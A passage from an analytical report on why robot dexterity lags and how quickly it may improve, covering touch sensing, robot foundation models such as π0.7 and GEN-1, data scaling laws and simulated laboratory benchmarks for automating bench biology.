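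Goldberg explains that YouTube doesn't close a third of the gap, even though it has enough hours of video to do so, because flat video doesn't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions. He doesn't expect computer vision to recover that motion soon.

Children are hard to explain for anyone who takes the figure of 100,000 years literally. A ten-year-old who can open every bottle in the kitchen has been alive for only about 88,000 hours and asleep for many of them. Those who expect slow progress can answer that evolution supplied the rest, which relies on the first premise again, but nobody knows how many hours of recordings that inheritance is equivalent to.

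The second premise is therefore accurate in that robots lack internet-scale data on handling objects. But 100,000 years is a poor estimate of how much data they need, and a forecast shouldn't treat it as a waiting time.

### What touch adds

Goldberg's argument concerns how much data robots have. Rodney Brooks, who has built robots at MIT and since then at several companies, thinks developers are collecting the wrong kind. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that neural networks never learned speech, images or language from raw data, contrary to what people say when they predict that robots will learn dexterity the same way. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods engineers had developed to preserve what a human listener needs. The image networks that succeeded in 2012 had a layered structure inspired by the visual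 cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into tokens.

In each case people had spent decades or centuries learning to record, store and transmit the signal, but nobody has done that for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, roughly 1,000 of them in each fingertip, and biologists have found 15 families of neurons involved in touch. Several humanoid companies train their robots mainly on video, which contains no touch data.

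Brooks supports the point with an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly, drops a match, can't pick it up from the table, and takes about four times as long.

The match-lighting experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws from it. The woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips. She could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and she had learned the skill with full sensation, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone could learn it without touch. It does suggest that people who lose fingertip sensation can still do the task, but slowly and unreliably, much like Physical Intelligence's robot.

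Other evidence suggests that sight can partly replace touch. For years, surgeons have stitched tissue with robotic instruments that gave them little or no sense of contact. The WetRobo coding agent used a camera to detect that a bottle had been pushed, which the force readings had missed. Physical Intelligence trained its robot on Holson's tasks by having people control it repeatedly, a method that Holson says usually records no touch data. The robot still succeeded about half the time.

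The front-end argument also has a weakness. Since 2020, image models called vision transformers have matched the older networks when given enough data, despite having much less built-in structure. Brooks could correctly reply that these models still start from photographs. Cameras existed before anyone trained a network on their output, but no equally good sensor exists yet for fingertips.

To collect touch data, Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand. When the wearer bends a finger, the robot finger bends too, and the wearer feels the resistance at the joints. Touch sensors in the robot hand record contact during real handling, in a form that a robot with the same hand can use. Brooks calls it a step beyond visual data but a long way from capturing everything that people sense.

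Researchers could settle how much touch matters by training the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with touch readings and once without, and comparing the results on a task such as threading a cap. A large difference would support Brooks and show developers that they should collect touch data. His third premise would then be a reason to expect faster progress once the sensors are good enough.

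Hands are a separate problem. In 1991, Moravec was already praising a three-fingered hand that could hold eggs and manipulate a string. But most robots still use two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says no one has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

Teleoperation is a simple way to test whether a robot is limited by its hand or its policy. If a person controlling the robot can do the task, the hardware is good enough for it. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a 2024 event, apparently with people controlling them, which Understanding AI takes as evidence that the hardware could tend bar but the software could not. People controlling the WetRobo arm and gripper could remove the bottle cap, so that task doesn't require better hardware either. Teleoperation is a weaker test of durability, because a handful of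 demonstrations can't show whether a finger will last for years.

### Whether difficulty predicts delay

The three premises, if true, explain why robots have been clumsy, but not how quickly they will improve. Computer vision was hard for decades and then improved abruptly. In one year, robots more than halved their time over 100 metres. Narayanan warns that the paradox can give false comfort about robotics, because researchers who treat the field as permanently hard won't be ready for a breakthrough.

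Holson's tasks show how hard it is to infer a rate of progress from recent events. His first list seemed likely to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed two thirds of it before the end of the year. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list, which included making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any task on the new list.

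Sceptics often point to self-driving cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said his team was committed to ensuring that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. A decade later Waymo, which grew out of that project, runs robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. This is a good reason to distrust impressive demonstrations, but a weaker guide to progress in laboratories, where a mistake usually ruins a flask of cells rather than killing someone. And a taxi service confined to certain cities has reached something like threshold A, reliable work in a place that engineers have prepared. Self-driving cars took about ten years to get there from the stage that some roboticists say manipulation has reached now.

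The conclusion that manipulation will "keep lagging behind reasoning" also compares two abilities that are both improving. Robots could lag behind language models indefinitely and still become good enough to passage cells, because that task doesn't get harder as the models improve.

Even Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will come eventually. His disagreement with the enthusiasts is about when, and the paradox can't settle that.

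### How well the paradox fits a laboratory

The paradox describes ordinary bench work surprisingly well. Dispensing exact volumes into 384 tiny wells is tedious and error-prone for a person but easy for a liquid handler, while opening the bag that the plates came in is easy for a person and hard for a robot.

Laboratories are easier for robots than kitchens in one important respect, which is that much of their equipment is standardised. Suppliers make millions of identical plates and tubes, so a robot that can hold one can probably hold the next. Engineers can fix a plate in a holder at a known position, so the robot barely needs to see it. Standardisation therefore reduces how much data a robot needs, because there is less variety to cover.

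But many of the objects are transparent, a property that household training data rarely include. Depth cameras generally judge distance from light reflected off a surface, and clear plastic lets much of that light through. The WetRobo agent could find its bottle cap by colour, but a clear bottle of salt solution with a clear cap would have given it much less visual information.

Laboratory targets are also small. Holson guessed in 2025 that robots trained from demonstrations were precise to about 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for handling towels. The wells of a standard 96-well plate are 9 mm apart, so an error of that size would put a pipette tip about one to three wells off target. Engineered systems such as the North Carolina robot are much more accurate, but they rely on measurement and calibration for a known instrument, which a policy working at an unfamiliar bench can't count on having.

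Touch is riskier in sterile work. A robot in a kitchen can nudge a cup to find out where it is, but a robot that brushes the inside of a flask's neck may ruin the culture. Even a robot with excellent fingertips would therefore sometimes have to rely on sight, as people do when they lower a pipette towards a layer of cells without touching it. Gripping is also harder because biologists wipe bottles with alcohol before putting them in the cabinet, and a damp cap slips at a grip force that would hold a dry one.

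Ryu, Ahn and Cho, in *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, suggest grading tasks by the ways robots fail at them. The categories are useful, though their company, RLWRLD, develops robots with dexterous hands and would benefit if buyers adopted the scheme. A robot may fail to find a grip that suits the object's shape, place its fingers inaccurately, act at the wrong moment, miss a slip that only force sensing would reveal, or fail to recover after a bad first attempt. Lifting a box tests one of these, while seating an electrical connector tests all five. Moving a plate between two holders is similar to lifting a box. Starting a screw cap straight on its thread is more like seating a connector, because the fingers hide the thread and a person finds it by feel.

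Laboratory workers do their jobs in gloves, which dull some of the sensation that Brooks considers essential. Some of their tools also do part of the work. The plunger of a manual pipette has two stops, one for drawing up the liquid and one for expelling the last drop, and a technician learns to feel the difference with her thumb. An electronic pipette moves the plunger with a motor, so a robot only has to trigger it. The bag around a stack of sterile flasks is harder to redesign. It is clear, changes shape when touched, and tears differently each time.

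## Robot foundation models and the case for fast progress

Forecasters who expect manipulation to improve quickly usually argue from the history of language models. In the last decade, language researchers found that adapting one large pretrained model to a task worked better than training a separate model for it. Robotics may be going through the same change. Epoch AI points out that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model. The Toyota Research Institute compared the two approaches over 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, and its pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

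If robot models improve with more data and size as language models have, engineers can collect more data, train a larger model and expect it to get better at handling bottle caps, flask bags and pipettes, instead of working on each task separately.

### How a VLA turns a picture into a movement

Physical Intelligence released its model π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA with about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Given an instruction such as "pick up the peeler", it works like this:

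1. Up to four cameras photograph the scene from the front, from each wrist and sometimes from behind. The model also gets up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken a second apart, and the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A vision-language model turns the images and the instruction into numbers that represent the scene and the request. This part is Google's Gemma 3, which learned from images and text before anyone connected it to a robot.
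3. A smaller network, the action expert, uses those numbers to compose a movement. It starts with random values and corrects them in five passes until they form a plausible movement.
4. The result is an action chunk, a list of 50 commands for the joints or the gripper. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second.
5. The robot performs the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces a new chunk from new images.

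The last step lets the robot correct itself. If the peeler slides, its new position appears in the next images, usually within half a second, and the next chunk can allow for it.

Starting from random values lets the action expert settle on one of several possible movements instead of averaging them. Suppose half the people in the training data reached around a bottle from the left and half from the right. A network that gave a single best guess might average the two paths and drive the gripper into the bottle.

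π0.7 receives no touch readings, and all the robots in its tests had simple two-fingered grippers. Brooks would expect both to hold it back, yet Ai and colleagues report that it peels cucumbers and operates an espresso machine.

### What pretraining, fine-tuning and practice add

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded movement more probable given the recorded moment. Formally, it maximises the average of log π(*a* | *o*, *C*), where *a* is the next action chunk, *o* is the recent images and joint positions, and *C* is the context, which includes the instruction.

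Pretraining applies this to recordings of many tasks, many robots and sometimes human hands. The vision-language model has already learned what a peeler looks like from web images and text, and the recordings teach it how to move. Fine-tuning continues the training on one task. Physical Intelligence, for example, collected under nine hours of demonstrations for most of the household tasks on Benjie Holson's list.

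Robots trained on demonstrations also learn people's mistakes and their pace, which is slow when they operate a robot remotely. Reinforcement learning can improve on the demonstrations. The robot practises and is trained to favour whatever led to success. Physical Intelligence had already used this method to train specialist models for folding laundry, building boxes and making espresso. It then added the specialists' recorded attempts to π0.7's training data. The single general model matched the specialists on all these tasks, and folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour.

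Optimists can point to a plausible way for progress to build on itself, since a skill that one robot learns by practising can become training data for a model that controls many robots. When Ai and colleagues left recordings from robots' earlier tests out of the training data, π0.7 did worse on every task they compared.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Earlier models from Physical Intelligence received only a short description of the task. π0.7 can also take an instruction for the current step, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and a setting for whether to control the joints or the gripper's position. A separate model generates the pictures.

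The model also receives labels giving each recording's length, a score from 1 to 5 for how well the task went, and any mistakes. When engineers run the model, they always ask for a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and set a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

These labels let developers use data they would otherwise discard. Ai and colleagues trained eight models on laundry recordings, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of them or the full set, with and without the labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while more data could make a model without labels worse.

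The shirt-folding result is better evidence of transfer. Physical Intelligence had collected folding data mostly on small, light arms, and none on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. π0.7 folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of trials. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried to fold a shirt with those arms. People controlling the small arms often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

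The comparison is with people operating an awkward robot remotely. Anyone folding the shirt with their own hands would do far better than 80%. But the result weakens one part of the case for slow progress, since it suggests that developers won't need new demonstrations for every arm a laboratory might own.

### The air fryer in the training data

The air-fryer test is harder to interpret. Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could put a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no robot demonstrations. The model failed when they gave it only the overall task, but succeeded when a person coached it through steps such as "open the air fryer". They then trained a second model on the coaching sessions to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with the person.

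According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, Physical Intelligence found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with footage from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. In the DROID footage, a different arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence calls these episodes "quite different" from the test, but The Decoder finds them structurally very close to it.

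Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can say for certain which tasks are new to a model with this much training data. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a robot that recombines familiar skills is still useful. That argument is reasonable for kitchens but less reassuring for laboratories, because it means success depends on how much related material the training data contain. Far fewer people have filmed themselves drawing liquid off a layer of living cells than opening drawers.

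Success rates also fall as tasks become less familiar. π0.7's success rate often exceeds 90% on tasks from its training data, but is 60 to 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

### Where robots stood in February 2026

Demonstrations like these come from the companies that sell the robots, so Epoch AI's February 2026 review is a useful outside check. It rates 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, using the best robot for each. None of the tasks is laboratory work, and "lab" in the ratings means a robotics laboratory.

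| Rating | What robots have shown | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Individual skills, under severe constraints | Inserting small objects precisely, cleaning a kitchen |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills, with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry, sorting packages |
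| Pilot deployment | Real use in a limited area or role | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

The contrast between picking and insertion matters most for a laboratory. Amazon's Vulcan robot picks and stows thousands of kinds of object, from books to bags of sweets, at close to human speed. Roboticists told Epoch AI that warehouse systems like it succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. These systems work in spaces that engineers designed around them, and Vulcan calls a person when it can't handle an item. This performance meets the report's threshold A for a very simple procedure.

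Precise insertion is closer to putting a tube into a centrifuge. Physical Intelligence's robot can put a key into a lock and turn it, but takes about five times as long as a person. In the videos it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, so Epoch AI suspects it had trained on those particular locks. The company's robot averaged about 52% on Holson's list, which he calls the Robot Olympics. Another system inserted four kinds of computer connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each, and the connectors were rigid, unlike flexible cables and vacuum pump tubing, which sag and twist.

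Epoch AI finds that robots typically work 3 to 10 times more slowly than people, but it considers the transfer of skills to new tasks and places the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one place, and Epoch AI advises readers to assume no transfer unless the developer has tested for it.

### What developers have reported since

Several companies have announced better results since the review, nearly all of them from their own tests. In April 2026, Generalist, a robotics company, released GEN-1 and claimed an average success rate of 99% on tasks where its previous model, GEN-0, managed 64%. The individual results were:

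| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing a phone into its case | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The two older systems' headline averages, 64% and 19%, exactly match their averages on these three tasks, so the comparison appears to cover only those tasks. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it attempted.

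The result is still striking because each task required only about an hour of robot data. Before that, GEN-1 learned from more than half a million hours of recordings, which came from people wearing inexpensive recording devices rather than from robots. GEN-1 also folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for GEN-0.

Generalist also published a run in which GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks in a row without anyone stepping in. If all 1,800 attempts succeeded and the run was typical, the true failure rate is probably below one in 600. That would match the per-step reliability of about 99.8% that a 50-step procedure needs. The 86 shirts it folded in a row are weaker evidence, since a robot that failed once in 100 attempts would have about a 42% chance of a run that long. The company chose which runs to show, and no outside group has published a replication.

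In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training. Its average success rate was 59% across ten tasks, such as opening a jar and taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of demonstrations and a very brief round of fine-tuning, the average rose to 83%. These are short, simple tasks, and Generalist describes skills learned from a single demonstration as more brittle than fine-tuned ones. But a biologist could record five minutes of demonstrations herself, which matters for threshold B.

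Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, can control whole humanoid robots as well as tabletop arms. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a companion model that follows video and organises the work, while the VLA controls the movements. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* collects DeepMind's success rates from other news reports. With the new model, robots unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but tied a trash bag only 44% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. A light bulb is rigid and turns around a fixed axis, like a bottle cap, whereas the bags are flexible, more like the clear wrapping around a stack of flasks.

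These figures are DeepMind's own, but they are more believable than most because they are unflattering. Kanishka Rao, one of its robotics directors, said that true dexterity remains a distant goal. For now, developers have to join a waitlist for access, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*.

Dream Labs took the opposite approach in October 2026, when it opened its model Dream-1 to anyone with a suitable robot, at prices starting from $3 an hour. Dream-1 is a world action model, a kind of policy that developers usually build from a video-generating model. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) claims that Dream-1 can control unfamiliar two-armed robots on unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar rooms. One video shows a robot at a partner's site in New York lifting a test tube from a loose rack. Dream Labs selected the clips, so they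 can't establish a success rate. But if outside users confirm the claim, a laboratory could try the model on a pair of arms costing about $2,000.

### How much data the next improvement needs

Recent results can't show whether progress will continue, so optimists rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the amount of training data and a model's error. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* proposes one of the form *L* = (*D*c/*D*)^*a*. Here *L* is the error in predicting the next movement, *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*c and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

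With an exponent of *a*, a developer needs 2^(1/*a*) times as much data to halve the error. GEN-1's half a million hours of data are a convenient starting point.

| Exponent *a* | Extra data needed to halve the error | Total, starting from 500,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 million hours |
| 0.3 | About 10 times | 5 million hours |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 16 million hours |
| 0.1 | About 1,000 times | 500 million hours |

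A dataset of five million hours is large but imaginable, whereas five hundred million hours is about 57,000 years, more than half of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. Two forecasters could therefore agree that robotics has a scaling law but disagree about whether anyone can afford to collect the data it requires.

Generalist's written report on GEN-0 gives no value for *a*, but it does report that the relationship held on every task the company measured. A model with one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. Researchers experimenting on small models might therefore wrongly conclude that more data no longer helps.

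In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. Software estimated the position of each hand from the video and converted it into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints. The estimates were noisy, but the models kept improving with more video. When the researchers kept only the wrist movements, the robots did poorly on every task. These results count against Goldberg's doubt that computer vision can recover useful finger movements from video.

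Their error followed a straight line against the logarithm of the data, *L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(*D*), rather than a power law, and the fit was almost perfect. The paper defines *D* in hours, but it is almost certainly in thousands of hours, because otherwise the squared error would be negative at 20,000 hours, which is impossible. With *D* in thousands, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002.

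A power law through the same two endpoints would have an exponent of about 0.16, so halving the error would take roughly 80 times as much data. This figure is crude because the published constants are rounded, but it falls between the case where a little more data is enough and the case where the amount needed is out of reach. The straight line can't continue forever, because it would reach zero error at about 3 million hours. No model can predict human movement perfectly, since people do the same task differently each time. Zheng and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond the range they measured.

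Forecasters also can't safely use an exponent from another project. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* finds power laws in models that learn by imitation, but the constants in those laws depend heavily on the task, the network's design and how it divides up its input, so an exponent for folding clothes may be wrong for pipetting.

### Whether a lower error means better work

Prediction error is useful to a laboratory only if it tracks how well robots perform physical tasks, and so far it seems to. As Zheng and colleagues increased the video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the robots' average score on real tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The tasks were unusually relevant to bench work and included unscrewing bottle caps and using a syringe to transfer liquid from one tube to another.

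But the score gives partial credit. A robot that grips the bottle and turns the cap three times gets 0.6 even if the cap never comes off, so an average of 0.71 doesn't mean that robots completed 71% of the tasks. The trend comes from five amounts of data, and the researchers also gave the robots up to 100 demonstrations of each task.

Generalist tested the same link with blind comparisons of GEN-0 models. More pretraining raised success on real robots, particularly when there were only 5.6 hours of data for the task. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required both the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data. If GEN-1's results with one hour of task data hold up, they are a large improvement.

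The link is likely to weaken for delicate work. A robot spends most of its time moving through empty air, where an error of a few millimetres does no harm. The same error as a cap meets its thread can ruin the attempt but barely changes the average error. Generalist's own experiments show that average error can mislead. The company also measured how often a model produced movements unlike the recorded ones, and found that some models with higher average error were better candidates for reinforcement learning.

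The variety of the data may also matter more than the number of hours. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Hu and colleagues in which performance in new settings improved as researchers added new rooms and objects, but soon levelled off when they added more demonstrations with the same ones. Ai and colleagues similarly found that removing the most varied fifth of π0.7's robot data did much more harm than removing a random fifth. For a company that wants to automate cell culture, an hour of data from each of a hundred laboratories would probably be more useful than a hundred hours from one.

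### Moved cameras and unfamiliar bottles

Even a model that performs well can depend on details a person would ignore. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested leading VLAs in simulation while changing things such as the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the lighting and the layout of the objects. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. The models also tended to ignore the wording of the instruction, which suggests they had memorised what usually happens in each scene.

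These were older models tested on a narrow benchmark, and broader training helps. Ai and colleagues told their robots to do the opposite of what the training data showed, such as putting dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. π0.7 followed these instructions much better than its predecessors. But it needed the generated pictures to move food from a microwave to a fridge after learning only the reverse.

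Tests on real robots often remove the variation that would reveal brittleness. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, the person resetting each trial used an overlay of the correct starting scene to return every object to nearly the same place. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a biologist learns little from it about how a robot would perform after a colleague has moved the bottles. In a harder test, the researchers gave a robot one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three water bottles. It scored 0.55, and in some of its failures it removed the cap but then lost its grip on the bottle. With a full bottle of medium, that could cause a spill, which would be worse than failing to open it. The VLA in the WetRobo trials failed completely when researchers moved it to a second laboratory.

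Developers can make brittleness matter less by making models quicker to adapt to new robots and tasks. DeepMind says one version of Gemini Robotics 2 can learn to control a new robot from fewer than 200 examples and a few hours of training. GEN-1.5 needs five minutes of demonstrations per task. At that rate, someone could demonstrate all 30 steps of a cell-culture session in two and a half hours, well within the working day that threshold B allows.

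The problem is reliability over a session of 30 steps. If each step succeeded 83% of the time, as in Generalist's tests, the robot would finish the session about once in 270 attempts. GEN-1's 99% success rate would raise that to 74% of attempts, but teaching the robot would take 30 hours of robot data, at an hour per step. Both calculations assume that handling flasks is no harder than opening jars or packing phones.

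## How much better simulation can speed things up

Simulation could reduce the 30 hours of robot data that GEN-1 might need to learn a cell-culture session. In simulation, a policy can drop a thousand flasks with no real spills to clean up. It Can Think estimated how long robots would need to collect their training data, and relied on simulation to cut that time tenfold. A laboratory will get a similar reduction only if the simulated flask behaves like a real one in the ways that matter for the job.

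### What each use of simulation has to get right

The most ambitious use of simulation is to train a policy that still works when developers run it on a physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Training can succeed despite many errors in colour, lighting and even friction, because developers can vary these from run to run until the real laboratory falls within the range, a technique called domain randomisation. It doesn't help with an error that appears in every run. If simulated caps never jam, for example, the policy won't learn what to do about a jammed cap.

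Testing can tolerate more simulator error. The Toyota Research Institute ran most of its trials of pretrained models in simulation. A developer choosing between two policies only needs the simulator to rank them correctly, so an error that halves every policy's score does no harm. A forecaster needs the score itself to be about right, which is hardest at the reliability that long procedures demand. Developers can run enough simulated trials to reveal a failure that happens once in 500 steps, but real failures that rare will often involve damp caps, torn bags and other things that nobody thought to simulate.

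Some tests need very little physics. For example, the coding agent that Oikawa and colleagues studied needed only the correct shapes and positions to check for collisions.

Simulation can also turn a few demonstrations into many. A person controls a real robot through a task several times, and software generates versions with different lighting, camera angles and object positions. Errors in contact forces matter less because the original recording contains a grip that worked. The method fails when a change requires a different movement. If the software shifts a bottle five centimetres to the left, the robot can use the same grip in a new place, but a wider bottle may need a grip that nobody has demonstrated.

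### Why walking transfers more readily than grasping

Robots that practise walking in simulation often walk well in reality, and physics helps explain why. Over a stride on level ground, the average upward force from the floor must equal the robot's weight, so a simulator that gets the details of each footfall wrong will still get that average right. The robot's makers can also measure its limbs and motors precisely. If a foot slips a little more than it did in simulation, the body tilts, and the next step can correct the tilt. Many slightly different gaits will also keep the robot upright.

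A grip has no such safeguard. If two fingers squeeze a bottle from either side, each with force *F*, and the friction coefficient between finger and bottle is *μ*, they can hold a weight of up to 2*μF*. A full 500 ml bottle of medium weighs about 5.5 newtons. In a simulator that sets *μ* at 0.5, a policy that squeezes with 7 newtons can hold up to 7 newtons, so it lifts the bottle easily. If alcohol on the real bottle lowers *μ* to 0.3, the same squeeze holds only 4.2 newtons, and the bottle falls before the robot can correct its grip.

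The policy could learn to squeeze harder, which would solve the problem for a sturdy bottle but would bend a thin plastic tube. Threaded caps are a bigger problem, because a cap that starts a degree or two off may jam instead of turning. A small error in the simulated forces can therefore turn a success into a failure.

Simulation should help laboratories sooner with lids, doors and buttons than with caps and pipettes, because the first group tolerates less precise contact. Pushing a lid shut, for example, is closer to walking than to threading a cap, because the robot can push almost anywhere along the edge.

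### What the simulated laboratories leave out

*AutoBio* (2025) is a simulated biology laboratory with 16 tasks, such as unscrewing a tube cap and loading a centrifuge. It models screw threads in unusual detail, treating the threads on the cap and tube as spirals and calculating where they touch. This allows a cap to sit half-engaged, which would be impossible if a simple formula linked the cap's turning to its rising. Liquids are modeled more crudely, with a flat surface that tilts as the tube moves, and they never ripple or pour.

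The developers trained two VLAs, π0 (an ancestor of π0.7) and RDT, on 100 computer-generated demonstrations of each of nine tasks, and tested them in the simulator. Even on the easy tasks, objects sometimes slipped from the gripper. On harder tasks, small errors built up as the arms turned a cap, and the models often put a tube in the wrong slot of a rack. They also did poorly with an instrument's control panel, partly because the camera images were too coarse to show the numbers clearly.

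In *LabUtopia*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated chemistry laboratory with 30 tasks at five levels of difficulty. They tested ACT and Diffusion Policy, two non-VLA policies that learn from demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations per task, ACT succeeded 72 to 97% of the time on single actions such as pouring and pressing. Success rates were much lower on long sequences. In a seven-stage task that involved drying beakers, ACT completed the first stage 81% of the time, the fourth 9% of the time and the last never. When Li and colleagues trained the policies on objects of several sizes and tested them on unfamiliar ones, the best success rate was 1.7%.

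LabUtopia can simulate flowing liquids, but its chemistry comes from a language model, which infers what colour a mixture should turn and what the reaction should produce. That is good enough for teaching a robot to notice a colour change, but it would be a poor way to find out whether an experiment works. Li and colleagues list the lack of tests on a physical robot as their main limitation.

*Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, June 2026) used simulation to get more training data from each demonstration. The team recorded 30 demonstrations for each of 12 tasks by steering a simulated arm with a keyboard. They then replayed the recordings with changes to the lighting, camera position, speed and joint angles, and kept only the replays in which the task still succeeded. The extra data raised the average success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, from 40% to 72%, and that of π0 from 37% to 44%.

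ACT improved on seven of the 12 tasks, but its average success rate slipped from 60% to 59% because it did far worse on two others. Its success rate fell from 58% to 3% at placing a tube on a balance, and from 67% to 5% at putting a pipette in its rack. Liu and colleagues suggest that broad changes to the movements can make a policy worse at tasks that need precise release. The typical random change to a joint was 0.005 radians, which shifts a gripper by 3.5 mm if it is 70 cm from that joint. An error of that size hardly matters for closing a lid but could easily tip over a free-standing tube.

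Some of Pipette's high scores also depend on shortcuts in the physics. The centrifuge lid opens once the gripper enters a zone around a virtual button, so SmolVLA's 99% on that task shows that it can find the button. Many real centrifuges also open with a button, but those buttons need a firm push. Liu and colleagues also made the simulated gripper very stiff to reduce slipping, so a policy trained there gets less practice handling slips, one of the most common causes of drops. They ran all their tests in simulation and name trials on real robots as a next step.

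In *LabVLA*, also published in June, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) used simulation mainly to produce training data. Their software generated 2,947 virtual objects and 10,000 laboratory scenes, and it can run the same procedure on 16 kinds of robot. They trained a VLA on the simulated demonstrations and recordings of real robots, then compared it with eight other VLAs on six LabUtopia tasks. LabVLA averaged 71.1% in familiar settings and 70.0% when they changed the scene or the objects' positions or appearance. The runner-up, π0, averaged about 63% in both.

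Pouring was the hardest task, and every policy failed at it more than half the time. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the precise tilt it requires and the lack of feedback about the liquid's level. The training data may also have contributed, because the liquid in their generated scenes is a coloured shape that the software moves from one container to the other once it classifies the pour as successful.

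LabVLA's lead over π0 is also hard to interpret because the software that generated its laboratory demonstrations runs on the same simulation platform, Isaac Sim, as the LabUtopia test. If Isaac Sim gets some contact force wrong, a policy can learn the wrong force in training and still pass the test, and the error would show up only on a real robot. LabVLA cites an earlier project, InternData-A1, in which a policy trained almost entirely on synthetic demonstrations matched π0 on real robots, so simulated data can clearly be useful. But that result is about robot manipulation in general and provides little evidence about handling pipettes or liquids.

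### Lids, caps and a real robot

The hardest of these tests, *DexBioLab* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October 2026. It has 14 tasks, most for robot hands with several fingers, and tests four policies on 12 of them. Two of the policies, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7, are VLAs. The other two are Diffusion Policy and Fast-WAM, which is a world action model like Dream-1. Each policy made 300 attempts at each task. The table gives the best result for eight of the tasks.

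| Task | Best success rate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Close the centrifuge lid | 100% | GR00T-N1.7 |
| Close the lid of a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples | 99.7% | Fast-WAM |
| Light a Bunsen burner | 77.7% | π0.5 |
| Attach a pipette tip | 20.7% | Fast-WAM |
| Move a tube to a named slot | 12.0% | GR00T-N1.7 |
| Draw up liquid with a pipette | 4.7% | Fast-WAM |
| Load the centrifuge | 1.0% | π0.5 |
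| Tighten a tube cap | 0.7% | π0.5 |

Results differed sharply between tasks with forgiving contact and those with unforgiving contact. GR00T-N1.7's earlier training included data on multi-fingered hands, which may have helped with the centrifuge lid but didn't make the model good with pipettes, tweezers or caps.

DexBioLab's flames, vapour and bubbles are purely visual. A flame can confuse the robot's cameras but can't heat anything, and Wu and colleagues accept that their liquids may not behave realistically. They had more success with the scenery, scanning six real laboratories and placing the simulated objects in front of the scanned backgrounds. This added only about 12% to the rendering time, and the method was about 70 times as fast as AutoBio's most realistic one.

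They also tested the backgrounds on a physical robot moving a tube from one rack to another. They trained one policy on 10 real demonstrations and 90 simulated ones with scanned backgrounds, and a second on the same mixture with plain backgrounds. An appendix describes training on 100 real demonstrations for this task, so the mixture is uncertain. In 20 trials each, the first policy earned 66% of the available points and the second 17%. A robot earned 8 points out of 10 for starting to insert the tube, so a score of 66% doesn't mean that two thirds of the tubes ended up in the rack.

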